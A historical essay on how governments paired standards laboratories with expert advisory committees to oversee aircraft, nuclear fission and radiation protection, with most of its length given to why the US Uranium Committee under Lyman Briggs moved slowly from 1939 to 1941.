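# Standards laboratories and expert advisory committees in the oversight of dangerous new technologies

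## What is a standards laboratory, and why put a committee beside it?

A standards laboratory is a national laboratory that maintains a country's units of measurement, calibrates instruments against them and writes test methods. It normally cannot license or forbid anything. An advisory committee is a group of experts whom officials appoint to advise them, though the officials can reject the advice. Governments have several times put such a committee beside a standards laboratory when a new technology looked dangerous or important to defence and few people in office understood it. Britain did so for aircraft in 1909. In the United States, the laboratory was the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. Committees based there worked out limits on radiation exposure from the 1930s, and its director chaired the Uranium Committee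 of 1939, the US government's first body on nuclear fission. A centre inside NIST now tests the most capable AI models.

### The daily work of measurement

Most of a standards laboratory's work is routine. In the year to June 1900, the small Office of Weights and Measures, from which the Bureau of Standards grew, compared 65 thermometers and 69 surveyors' tapes, marked and verified 772 sugar flasks, and answered 75 requests for information, according to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards*. Customs officers used flasks like these to set the duty on imported sugar, so a flask that held slightly too much could lead them to charge the wrong amount.

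Buyers and sellers could not easily do this for themselves. The physicist Henry Rowland told Congress in 1900 that the electric light companies had agreed to call a certain lamp "2,000 candlepower", although it gave only 400 to 500 by British or German standards. NIST's *Measures for Progress*, an official history of the Bureau, recounts his testimony and that of instrument makers' allies, who complained that American manufacturers had to send their electrical meters to Germany for recalibration. The meters were good, but customers did not know or accept the makers' own standards.

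The Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, the German laboratory that checked those meters, was founded in 1887 under the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. *Der Genius Loci*, a history from the laboratory's modern successor, PTB, calls it the world's first national institute of metrology, the science of measurement. The American physicist Henry Carhart, who worked there as a guest in late 1899, described its two divisions in *The Imperial Physico-Technical Institution in Charlottenburg* (1900). One did research in physics that needed more uninterrupted time and better equipment than a university could offer, and the other tested and certified instruments for industry. The two jobs depended on each other. Physicists at the time defined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, by the resistance of a specified thread of mercury. Every year the staff had to compare their working resistance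 standards with the mercury ones to catch any drift before they could certify anyone else's.

Carhart's accounts also show that fees for calibration and testing brought in about 40,000 marks a year, against running costs of about 334,000. Customers therefore covered roughly an eighth of the budget and the state paid the rest, which made it easier for the staff to give a customer bad news. Industry did help to found the laboratory, though, as the electrical manufacturer Werner Siemens had given land worth 500,000 marks.

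Britain followed with the National Physical Laboratory in 1899, under the physicist Richard Glazebrook, and Congress created the Bureau of Standards in 1901. The American law listed six functions:

- keeping the national standards
- comparing other standards with them
- constructing new standards when necessary
- testing and calibrating instruments
- solving problems "which arise in connection with standards"
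- determining physical constants and the properties of materials

The Bureau had "no regulating or policing powers", according to NIST's history, and Congress left enforcement to the states. But the clause about solving problems was broad, because almost any new technology eventually raises a problem of measurement. NIST's *The National Bureau of Standards at Mid-Century* recounts that by 1950 the Bureau's work ranged from clinical thermometers to radio waves and the corrosion of buried gas pipelines. A government facing a new hazard could give the Bureau the job without passing a new law.

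Outsiders oversaw these laboratories from the start. The German emperor appointed a governing board, the Curatorium, which chose the officials and received the president's yearly plan of work. In the United States, the Treasury secretary appointed a visiting committee of five scientists and industrialists, who inspected the Bureau at least once a year. Such bodies look after a laboratory as an institution, while a committee on aircraft or uranium helps a government deal with one technology.

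### What a committee adds

A regulator, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, can make or enforce binding rules and penalise those who break them. A public inquiry usually investigates a past accident or scandal, hears witnesses, publishes its findings and closes. An advisory committee mostly looks ahead, takes questions from officials, and can sit for decades without issuing an order. These differences are somewhat less clear in practice, because people may treat a respected committee's numbers as rules, as many did with radiation limits, even though the committee cannot enforce them.

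A standards laboratory and an expert committee can each supply what the other lacks. The laboratory has instruments, trained staff and a reputation for neutrality, since it sells no product and has spent years telling manufacturers how accurate their instruments are. However, its staff may have little idea of what an admiral needs to know about an airship, and they do not ordinarily have access to the prime minister. Committee members can bring judgement from universities and industry, and some can bring access to ministers and the armed services, but without a laboratory they can only argue about questions that need measurement. The pairing is also quick to set up, because the laboratory already exists.

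### Britain's aeronautics committee of 1909

The first lasting example came in 1909, a year after Wilbur Wright's flights in France had shown European governments what an aeroplane could do. On 5 May the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the House of Commons that the navy and army would divide the work of building airships and aeroplanes. According to Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates, he also said that the National Physical Laboratory would set up a special department at Teddington to investigate problems of flight. A new committee, the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, would supervise that work and advise the Admiralty and the War Office, the ministries for the navy and army.

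The committee's first report set out who did what, in a passage reprinted in Alex Roland's official history of its American counterpart (Roland (1985), in *Model Research*). The committee would study flight scientifically, choose the problems for experiment and discuss what the results meant in practice. The laboratory would do the experiments, and the Admiralty and the War Office would remain responsible for building and using aircraft. (Roland's own narrative names the Royal Aircraft Factory as the laboratory's new adjunct, but Asquith described a department at Teddington and spoke separately of the army's Balloon Factory at Aldershot.) Reports kept at Cranfield University show the sort of work that followed. In one case, researchers ran experiments to supply data that the Admiralty's airship designers wanted for the control surfaces of a new class of airship.

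We can see how an arrangement like this works by asking who chairs the committee, who appoints its members, what it is asked, what it can spend or forbid, who sees its advice, and who can overrule it.

Lord Rayleigh, a Nobel laureate in physics, was president of the 1909 committee, and Glazebrook, the laboratory's director, was chairman. This was odd on paper, because the committee supervised the laboratory's work on flight. It was useful that Glazebrook knew what his staff could test and how soon, but he also helped judge their work and perhaps had a reason to favour questions that his laboratory could answer. The main checks inside the committee were Rayleigh's seniority and the eight other members.

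Asquith appointed the committee's members himself. Besides Rayleigh and Glazebrook, he named a general to represent the army, a captain to represent the navy, the director of the Meteorological Office, and five other scientists and engineers. He listed nobody as a manufacturer's representative, although the committee held one of its first ten meetings at the Vickers works in Barrow.

A further government statement on 20 May narrowed the committee's task. The committee had no general duty "either to construct or invent", and its function was "not to initiate, but to consider what is initiated elsewhere". The Science Museum Group's *Aeronautical Research Council* likewise says that it could study only the problems that others referred to it. This is slightly at odds with the first report, in which the committee was to determine what the experimenters should work on. Most likely, the services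 brought the problems and the committee decided how to turn them into experiments. If so, the committee had no obvious way to take up a danger that neither service had thought to ask about.

The committee could not forbid anything, and it had little money to spend. According to *Aeronautical Research at the NPL*, the Treasury granted it £1,923 13s 5d for seven months of 1909, or about £275 a month, and gave it a grant at the same rate for 1910. All of this money went to work at the laboratory.

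The committee's advice went first to the people who had asked for it. Officers of both services sat on it, and six of the first ten meetings took place at the War Office, so the military heard the discussion as well as the conclusions. Asquith received an annual report, which also appeared in print in 1910.

The Admiralty and War Office decided what to build and could easily ignore the committee's advice. But the committee could take its case above them, because it answered to the prime minister as chairman of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning. This access to the prime minister was probably its most valuable asset. From 1918 the committee reported to whichever minister was responsible for aeronautical research, though it stayed independent of any department. It continued under later names until 1979.

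### The American copy

American aviation enthusiasts originally wanted a laboratory but got a committee instead. Roland traces their first plan to 1911, when they hoped that the Smithsonian Institution, the national museum and research body, would run an aeronautical laboratory on the grounds of the Bureau of Standards. After a newspaper leaked the plan, a rear admiral objected that the navy's tank for testing ship models could already do much of the work, the army refused to leave the subject to the navy, and the plan failed. A presidential commission tried again in 1913 but quarreled over who should own the laboratory. Samuel Stratton, the Bureau's director, reportedly wanted it for himself.

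Charles Walcott, the head of the Smithsonian, then asked Congress for something much smaller, a committee on the British pattern with $5,000 a year for five years and no laboratory of its own. Congress passed it as an addition to the navy's budget on 3 March 1915. The statement of purpose copied half its wording from the British committee's and paraphrased the rest. The army and navy each had two seats, the Weather Bureau, the Bureau of Standards and the Smithsonian each had one, and private members had five. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the navy, had pressed for a government majority, arguing that the interests of private parties "must be more or less commercial".

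The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, or NACA, copied the British committee without the laboratory that made it useful. Stratton was a member, but an army general chaired the committee. Its funding was about a third of the British grant, which came to roughly $16,000 a year at the exchange rate of the time. Within months the members asked for $85,000, more than half of it for a laboratory. The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, told President Wilson that in asking for buildings they were "getting outside of their position as advisors merely", and Wilson agreed.

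The NACA eventually got its laboratories and became a research agency headed by a committee. Roland credits its wind tunnels with early success, but he also thinks that committees can "elevate consensus over wisdom", and he finds that industry, at first kept out of the NACA's councils, came to dominate them. His criticisms may need some discounting, since he admits he was more alert to the NACA's failings than to its virtues. But he also points out that nearly everyone else in a position to judge the NACA had some reason to praise it.

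The engineer Vannevar Bush admired the NACA and was its chairman when war broke out in Europe. The Department of Energy's *National Defense Research Committee* reports that he feared the United States was unprepared. He used the NACA as his model for a committee to organise science for the war. President Roosevelt approved it in June 1940 after a meeting of less than ten minutes, according to *The Manhattan Project*, and the new National Defense Research Committee promptly took over the Uranium Committee. Bush kept very little of Glazebrook's arrangement. He retained the idea of independent scientists with a direct line to the head of government, but no longer put a standards laboratory at the centre.

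The founders of these committees could largely settle the six questions as they liked. Congress limited that freedom for later American committees with the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* explains that Congress acted partly because many people thought existing committees were wasteful and poorly supervised. The Act's current text, *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022) in the U.S. Code, calls for a membership with "fairly balanced" points of view and leaves decisions to the president or a federal officer unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. A federal official must chair or attend every meeting and may adjourn it. Meetings are open to the public, but the president or the head of the agency may close part of one, with written reasons, if it would disclose properly classified matters. The committee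 must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. The Act exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency and those made up wholly of federal employees.

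## Why did the Uranium Committee of 1939 move so slowly?

In October 1939 President Roosevelt asked Lyman Briggs, the director of the Bureau of Standards, to chair a small committee on uranium. Chemists in Berlin had discovered ten months earlier that the uranium atom can split, and several physicists feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. The US government did not decide on an all-out effort to build one until December 1941. Some of the physicists blamed Briggs for the delay, and he was cautious. But he also had very little money, his superiors doubted that a bomb would come in time for the war, and the physics was uncertain.

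Physicists in 1939 saw one possible way to get power from uranium and another to make a bomb, but nobody knew whether either would work. Both depended on neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus. A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it, which is called fission, and the split releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If enough of these split other nuclei, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. However, more than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Nearly all the rest is uranium-235, which splits easily. One method was to slow the neutrons with a "moderator" such as graphite, a form of carbon, because uranium-238 absorbs fewer slow neutrons. A large pile of graphite and uranium might then produce power. The other method was to separate the uranium-235, which might make a bomb, but the two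 kinds of uranium are hard to separate because they are chemically identical and weigh almost the same.

### The first $6,000

George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia University, made the first approach to the government in March 1939. He telephoned the Navy Department and arranged a meeting for Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee who led Columbia's experiments on fission. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the bomb project, the navy expressed interest and asked to hear of any progress, but nothing else came of the meeting.

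Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia, appealed to President Roosevelt instead. He and another Hungarian, Eugene Wigner, enlisted Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to Roosevelt on 2 August. Einstein wrote that chain reactions in uranium would probably produce large amounts of power, that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, and that he believed the German government was supporting such research. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, did not take the letter to the White House until 11 October, according to *The Manhattan Project*. War had broken out in Europe in the meantime, and Sachs wanted to present the matter aloud so that it would come in "by way of the ear", as *The S-1 Committee* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) quotes him. Roosevelt told his aide, General Edwin Watson, that the matter required action.

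The president had no science office. Briggs was his principal official counsellor on scientific matters, according to NIST's *World War II*, so he was a natural choice. The Bureau also had some experience of the subject. In 1931 the chemist Harold Urey told Fred Mohler, of the Bureau's atomic physics section, that he suspected a heavier form of hydrogen existed. Mohler pointed him to the Bureau's low-temperature laboratory, where repeated distillation of liquid hydrogen gave a sample rich enough to prove it, according to NIST's *The Time of the Great Depression*. Urey won the Nobel Prize for the discovery. But according to the same history, the Bureau's own radiation studies had little to do with the more advanced nuclear physics under way elsewhere. Briggs himself was 65 and had made his name in soil physics.

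His two colleagues on the committee were Colonel Keith Adamson of the army and Commander Gilbert Hoover of the navy, both ordnance officers. None of the three was a nuclear physicist. According to Smyth, Roosevelt asked them to look into the problem. The Department of Energy's *Early Uranium Research* adds that they were to recommend a suitable role for the federal government. They reported to the president, usually through Watson. They had no budget and could not order anyone to do anything.

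The committee first met on 21 October 1939. Szilard, Wigner and a third Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, came as guests, along with Sachs, Mohler and Richard Roberts of the Carnegie Institution, a private research body in Washington. A memorandum by Szilard apparently supplied much of the agenda. Eleven days later Briggs and the two officers sent Roosevelt eight recommendations and told him that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible. They wanted the government to obtain four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, although the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* describes the request for oxide as conditional on the first experiments going well. According to Smyth, the other recommendations were general or came to nothing.

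The army and navy contributed $3,000 each, and Briggs reported the transfer to Watson on 20 February 1940, sixteen weeks after the recommendations. This was a tiny sum even for the Bureau, whose working funds for that year exceeded $3 million. The physicists may have been partly to blame, since Szilard later wrote that he and his friends had at first wanted official government recognition more than money.

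By its second meeting, on 27 or 28 April (the Department of Energy and Smyth give different dates), the committee had learned from experiments that slow neutrons split only the uranium-235. It had also heard reports that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had switched to uranium research. Sachs and Szilard wanted to push ahead. The committee agreed that the work should go faster but made no definite recommendation, because Fermi's group was about to finish measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs. If carbon absorbed too many, a graphite pile would not work.

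An encouraging answer came within weeks. By 15 May Sachs was telling Watson that carbon absorbed appreciably fewer neutrons than physicists had thought. On 1 June he, Briggs and Urey met an admiral to discuss approaching Union Minière, the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo. Briggs then called Fermi, Szilard, Wigner and four other scientists to the Bureau on 15 June. They asked for about $40,000 for further measurements and about $100,000 for an "intermediate" experiment, with a fifth to a quarter of the uranium and graphite they thought a chain reaction would need.

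### A new owner and three reviews

Roosevelt placed the committee under Vannevar Bush's new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) that same day. Bush kept Briggs as chairman, as the president had instructed, but replaced the two officers with scientists, including Pegram, Urey and the physicists Merle Tuve, Jesse Beams and Ross Gunn. The committee still drew up the programme, but the NDRC now decided what to pay for. Smyth notes that the money still came from the army and navy at first.

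The new arrangement brought more expertise and put Briggs under a chairman who could see the president when he needed to. It brought little money, as the main requests and grants show.

| Request | Grant |
|---|---|
| November 1939: four tons of graphite and up to 50 tons of uranium oxide | February 1940: $6,000 |
| June 1940: about $140,000 for measurements and an intermediate experiment | November 1940: $40,000 |
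| July 1941: $335,000 for several projects | July 1941: $267,000 |

The November 1940 contract went to Columbia and was meant to cover both lines of work proposed at the June meeting, for less than a third of the price. The physicists had spent very little before then; Smyth mentions about $3,200 of the original $6,000, for graphite and cadmium. The last row combines two accounts that may not describe exactly the same list. NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)*, the Bureau's official history, itemises proposed grants totalling $335,000, while Smyth gives the smaller sum as what the NDRC approved on 18 July. The largest item was $167,000 for a pilot plant to make heavy water, another possible moderator, while work on plutonium, the new element that would fuel one of the first two bombs used in war, was to get $8,000.

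By November 1941 the NDRC had approved sixteen uranium projects for a total of about $300,000, while its budget for one radar laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was several million dollars. Scientists also left uranium research for radar. In the spring of 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson discovered that uranium-238 turns into heavier elements when it absorbs neutrons, but McMillan then went to MIT to work on radar instead of following up the discovery.

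In the spring of 1941 Briggs decided to get an outside opinion. At his request, Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences, the country's main honorary society for scientists, to appoint a review committee. Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, chaired the committee, which was asked to judge the military importance of uranium and say how much money should go to the work.

The National Academy of Sciences committee reported in May. It mainly recommended six months of strongly intensified effort, after which a similar committee should review the results and decide whether to continue. Compton and his colleagues listed three military uses. Aircraft might scatter radioactive material over enemy territory, though not before 1943. A uranium pile might drive submarines and other ships, but this would take at least three years from the first chain reaction. They put bombs last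 and did not expect one before 1945. They thought a chain reaction in natural uranium was more likely than not, and that physicists might achieve one within eighteen months with enough support. Fermi gave his own graphite experiment an even chance of success.

People often describe this first review as cautious, and it was cautious about the bomb, but Compton's committee also warned against letting an enemy be first to put fission to military use. It doubted that anyone could achieve a usable chain reaction for much less than $2 million. Its forecast for the bomb turned out to be right, although the committee could not have foreseen the size of the effort that would make it come true. The committee made a more revealing remark about staff when it reassured readers that most of the project's physicists were not qualified for important jobs elsewhere in national defence.

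Bush asked for a second report with more attention to engineering, and the committee took on two engineers from industry to write it. In September Compton and the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested a third to James Conant, the chemist who now ran the NDRC. New measurements had made a uranium-235 bomb look more likely, and the news from Britain was encouraging. Compton submitted the third report on 6 November 1941.

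The British news came from the MAUD committee, a group of physicists who had concluded that a bomb was feasible and that Britain should pursue it urgently. Bush and Conant saw a draft of its report informally during the summer, and MAUD's chairman, G. P. Thomson, gave Conant the official version on 3 October. They did not show it to Compton's committee, so the two countries reached their conclusions independently, which made their agreement more convincing. Bush told Roosevelt that the Academy's report was the more conservative of the two.

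In October, without waiting for the Academy's third report, Bush explained the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. They agreed on a broader programme with a special source of funds. They also limited discussion of policy to six people: the president, the vice president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, Bush and Conant. Briggs, who still chaired the uranium committee, was not included.

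Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development in June 1941, with Bush as director, because the NDRC could pay for research but lacked the authority to turn the results into equipment. Over the summer, Briggs's committee gained more physicists and became the Uranium Section, later called "S-1". NIST's history credits S-1 with recommending an all-out effort a week before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Smyth, who had joined the section that summer, attributes the decision to Bush. Smyth's version is probably nearer the truth, since Bush had already obtained the president's agreement.

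The programme moved quickly after that. In December 1941 Bush took it under his own supervision and put Compton, Lawrence and Urey in charge of research. On 18 December Compton proposed a timetable with the first chain reaction by January 1943 and a bomb by January 1945. In June 1942 the army took over engineering and construction, and a smaller S-1 Executive Committee replaced the section, with Conant as chairman and Briggs as an ordinary member. Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the chain reaction on 2 December 1942, a month ahead of Compton's timetable. By May 1943 the army had also taken over the research contracts, and the committee met for the last time that September.

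The Bureau's laboratory was more useful to the project than its director's committee. Commercial graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a small amount can stop a chain reaction. The Bureau chemist Clement Rodden developed a reliable way to measure the boron, which allowed manufacturers to make purer graphite. The problem was essentially solved by the middle of 1942. His colleague James Hoffman had found in the summer of 1941 that ether could extract uranium from its ores almost free of impurities. Bureau staff tested nearly 9,000 samples for the bomb project by the end of 1945. The pile in Chicago could hardly have run without the laboratory's work, which was ordinary for a standards laboratory.

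### How the physicists kept fission quiet

The first attempts at secrecy came from scientists, before the government took any interest. Szilard had worried about a nuclear chain reaction since 1933, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found the idea alien. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard put the same proposal to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely, took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

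By mid-March Fermi and Szilard had each helped to show that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and then argued for days about whether to publish them. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. Szilard's friends cabled colleagues abroad to suggest that authors keep submitting papers, to establish who had been first, and that editors delay printing them until it was safe. Two leading British physicists promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but agreed to it.

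The proposal to withhold papers on fission failed in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot's group had just published its own evidence of the neutrons released in fission, and Joliot declined to stop publishing. Smyth attributes his refusal to a letter that had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart found other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and needed to be first if he was to raise money for research on nuclear power. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department. Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. Most physicists went on publishing for another year, though a few voluntarily withheld their papers.

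Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, revived the idea in April 1940 by proposing that the National Research Council, the Academy's working arm, set up a committee to control publication in American scientific journals. The council's Reference Committee eventually covered every field of possible military interest. Breit chaired its subcommittee on fission, whose other members were Briggs, Pegram, Urey, Beams and Wigner. An editor who had doubts about a paper sent it to Breit, either directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually circulated it to the other members and then told the editor whether to print it.

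Compliance was voluntary, but the editors and authors complied, and Smyth calls the scheme very successful. It worked partly because the scientists had designed it themselves and because authors could hope to publish and get credit after the war. It also became easier with time, since most American physicists soon went into war work and submitted few papers. The measurement showing that carbon would serve as a moderator stayed unpublished, as did the idea that a pile could make a new element suitable for bombs.

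The government added its own restrictions. When Bush reorganised the Uranium Committee in June 1940, he barred foreign-born scientists from membership, in deference to the army and navy. This excluded Fermi, Szilard, Wigner and Teller, who had supplied most of the original committee's expertise. Wigner could not sit on the committee that planned the research, even though he could help decide which papers other physicists might publish. The rule may not have been absolute, since Smyth lists Breit, who was born in the Russian Empire, as a member of the new committee. The excluded scientists also continued to contribute. Briggs authorised Breit to consult Wigner and Teller, which he did often, and Fermi and Szilard continued their work at Columbia. By the summer of 1941 Fermi was chairing the section's theory group, with Szilard as a member.

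The best-known story about secrecy comes from Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the MAUD committee. He flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why the Americans had said so little about the British findings, and called on Briggs in Washington. According to Oliphant, "this inarticulate and unimpressive man" had locked the reports in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Oliphant then went to see Lawrence and other physicists, and told the Americans plainly that they should be working on a bomb.

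Oliphant's account of the safe is an angry man's recollection and gives only his side. But Samuel Allison, then a new member of Briggs's section, also remembered being surprised at how little the members had heard, so the outline is probably true. The effect of the safe is harder to judge. Briggs's members might have pressed him harder if they had known about the report, but Bush and Conant, who controlled the money and had the power to act, had learned of the British conclusions separately that summer.

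### Four explanations of the delay

Many of the physicists blamed the chairman, Lyman Briggs. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, complained in early 1941 that Briggs was "by nature slow, conservative, methodical" and used to the pace of a government bureau in peacetime. Wigner said that working with the authorities had felt like swimming in syrup. NIST's own history gives a favorable account of Briggs, but says that his real interest was in power, not a bomb. It quotes his June 1941 reply to a New Hampshire man who had heard that householders would soon keep a thousand years' fuel in the cellar. Briggs told him there was no need "to feel unduly alarmed about smashing atoms", because so far it had always taken more energy than it gave back. This was true, and secrecy prevented him from saying much else, but the historian thought that the reply partly reflected Briggs's own view.

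Much can be said in Briggs's defence. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lyman Briggs* points out that he was in poor health and struggled to find the money the physicists wanted. He was also running a laboratory with about 950 staff as it prepared for war. In June 1940 his advisers proposed $140,000, and the NDRC funded less than a third of it. He asked for the outside review himself, which suggests he was not trying to avoid scrutiny. Arthur Compton's committee then recorded that Briggs had argued for a greater effort on behalf of his members, and it congratulated them on their "excellent progress". Bush kept him on through two reorganisations and shared his doubts, worrying that the work would produce power plants too late to affect the war. From June 1940 Bush could have replaced Briggs's programme with a larger one, so he must bear at least as much responsibility as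 Briggs for the slow pace of the second year.

Even so, Briggs seems to have been a poor choice for this job. A more forceful chairman with the same $6,000 could have gone back to the president in March 1940 and asked for more. Sachs, who held no office, spent that spring doing roughly that.

A second explanation is that nobody had asked the committee a clear question. In 1940 its official task was to investigate "the possible relationship to national defense of recent discoveries in the field of atomistics". Those instructions let it study power, submarines, radioactive dust and bombs in any order, and set no deadline. The reviews of 1941 suggest that clearer questions helped. The first considered how much money the work deserved, and produced a budget and a timetable within weeks. Bush then asked specifically about engineering, and by November the committee was concentrating on a uranium-235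 bomb.

But the mandate did not keep anyone from seeing the danger, because Briggs and the two officers had mentioned a bomb to Roosevelt in their first report. Each review also had better data than the last, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better questions. The more serious defect was probably that the committee could recommend work but could not pay for it. Its first sponsors, the army and navy, needed guns and ships and had little reason to spend their own money on a physics experiment.

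Secrecy is the third possible cause. Karl Compton blamed it in the same complaint, and his brother's committee wrote that it was "vital" for researchers to know of one another's advances. The committee's recommendations suggest that information was not flowing well. It wanted a new research group of five, including Fermi, partly so that new results would reach the people who needed them. It also suggested flying Hans Halban over from Cambridge, where he had found encouraging signs of a chain reaction in uranium and heavy water.

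The timing suggests that secrecy was not the main cause, however. Progress was slowest in the first six months, between October 1939 and April 1940, when the refugees were attending meetings and physicists were still publishing fairly freely. Breit's screening came later and did little harm to people inside the project, since it was meant to keep papers out of journals. Restrictions within the programme did more harm, probably delaying work by weeks or months in 1941, when people who should have read the British reports did not.

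The remaining explanation is that the physics was uncertain, and it was. Smyth quotes Pegram telling Briggs in August 1940 that the spring's experiments had left a chain reaction "not definitely proven", though even further from being disproven. Fermi, who understood the problem as well as anyone, was cautious. A small budget and a step-by-step approach look reasonable on that evidence. At the end of 1941 Fermi's experimental pile at Columbia had still not produced a chain reaction, mainly because of boron in the uranium, and greater urgency would not have removed the boron without better chemistry.

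I would give this explanation more weight for 1939 than for 1941. 

Uncertainty justifies holding off on a factory, but not on a $100,000 experiment that would reduce the uncertainty. The Americans also spent most of their effort on whether slow neutrons could sustain a reaction in natural uranium, which mattered most for power. For a bomb, the more important question was how much nearly pure uranium-235 it would take, since such a bomb would work with fast neutrons and need no moderator. Two physicists in England had worked out a rough answer by March 1940.

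The four explanations overlap, and all involve the shortage of money. The physics justified a slow start. After the carbon result came in May 1940, the delay was due more to the low priority that Bush and the armed services gave uranium, and to a chairman who did little to change their minds.

### Britain and Germany

The two physicists in England were Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazi persecution at the University of Birmingham. The British authorities classed them as enemy aliens and kept them out of secret work on radar, which left them free to think about uranium. They calculated that a bomb might need only one to ten kilograms of pure uranium-235. Most physicists had assumed it would take tons of natural uranium, too much for any aircraft to carry.

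Oliphant passed their memorandum to the government's scientific advisers, who set up the MAUD committee in the spring of 1940. Thomson, its chairman, was a professor at Imperial College in London, and its leading members were university physicists. The committee was as nervous about foreigners as the Americans were, and at first it excluded Frisch and Peierls from discussions of their own idea. It soon found a place for them on a technical subcommittee. By 15 July 1941 it had a final report, which estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. (The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates the report to March 1941, but Smyth's July date fits the rest of the record better.)

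Thomson's committee took about fifteen months. Briggs's committee had started half a year earlier and had nothing comparable to show by then. Thomson had some advantages over Briggs. Britain was already at war, so nobody needed persuading that a German bomb would be a disaster, and Frisch and Peierls had given him a definite claim to check. His committee's job was also easier in one respect, because it only had to say whether a bomb was possible. Britain could not afford to build one alone, so Oliphant was in Washington to seek American help.

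Germany had the arrangement most like the American one. Abraham Esau, who headed physics in the government's research council, called a meeting on uranium in Berlin in April 1939, nearly six months before Briggs's committee first met. He became president of the Reichsanstalt, the German standards laboratory, the same year. The army's ordnance office started its own uranium project and pushed him aside that autumn. The army lost interest in 1942, when it no longer expected a weapon in time to affect the war, and at the end of that year Esau took charge of the research as plenipotentiary for nuclear physics. Walther Gerlach, a Munich physicist, replaced him about a year later.

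According to NIST's history, Allied investigators who followed the advancing armies into Germany found that "nothing like a real effort" had taken place there. The history attributes this to Nazi ideology and the death or flight of the country's best scientists. Its assessment of the German work is a little harsh, since German physicists did build experimental piles with uranium and heavy water. But they never achieved a chain reaction, and Germany never built anything like the American separation plants.

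We can learn only a little from three cases. The British one is the most useful, because Thomson's committee worked from much the same physics as the Americans but reached a firm conclusion sooner. Uncertain physics therefore cannot explain the whole American delay. The German case shows that the head of a standards laboratory could act early, so holding that post does not necessarily lead to delay.

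We cannot tell from this comparison whether Roosevelt should have picked a professor instead of Briggs. Thomson was a professor, but he also had a war close to home, a more specific question and the Frisch–Peierls calculation, and three countries are too few to separate the effects of these differences. A committee's speed also doesn't predict which country gets a bomb. The United States had the slower committee but built the weapon first, because it could spend over $2 billion on factories that Britain and Germany could not match. Szilard believed that official sluggishness had delayed the project by at least a year. He may have been right about the research, but after an earlier decision the Americans would still have had to find the purification methods, design the plants and build them in the middle of a war.

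## How did a committee based at the Bureau of Standards set radiation limits?

While Briggs was struggling to find money for uranium, another committee at his Bureau was already advising American hospitals on how much radiation their staff could receive. The Advisory Committee on X-Ray and Radium Protection could not inspect hospitals or fine anyone, but states and federal agencies copied its limits into their rules. Lauriston Taylor, a Bureau physicist, led it for 48 years. The committee did well early on largely because physicists had agreed how to measure X-rays before it tried to limit exposure to them. Its later troubles came mostly from the question of how much risk people should have to accept, which measurement could not settle.

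### Injuries without a measure

Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and doctors soon reported skin damage among people who worked with them. *Childhood exposure to external ionising radiation and solid cancer risk* (Sadetzki and Mandelzweig, 2009) dates the first reported death from radiation-induced skin cancer to 1904. Taylor's own account, *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (National Bureau of Standards, 1981), says that the German radiological society issued rules for protection in 1913 and British radiologists followed in 1915. But nobody writing such rules could say how much radiation was too much, because there was no common unit. Many doctors judged a dose by whether it reddened the skin, which depended on the patient and the kind of X-rays.

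Radium was easier to measure, and so valuable that buyers insisted on having it measured. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) gives a price of $100,000 a gram, at a time when gold cost 66 cents a gram. The Bureau's small Radium Section made more than 1,400 calibrations in the year to June 1920. Its head, Noah Dorsey, suffered burns to his hands and resigned exhausted after six and a half years. In 1922 the Public Health Service began an 18-month study of twelve people who worked or had worked there. The investigators placed dental X-ray film on the workers' bodies and found that their foreheads were receiving large doses. They also found that some radium containers leaked radioactive gas, and recommended electric fans. They did not realise that radium, which behaves chemically like calcium, would settle in the bones of anyone who swallowed it.

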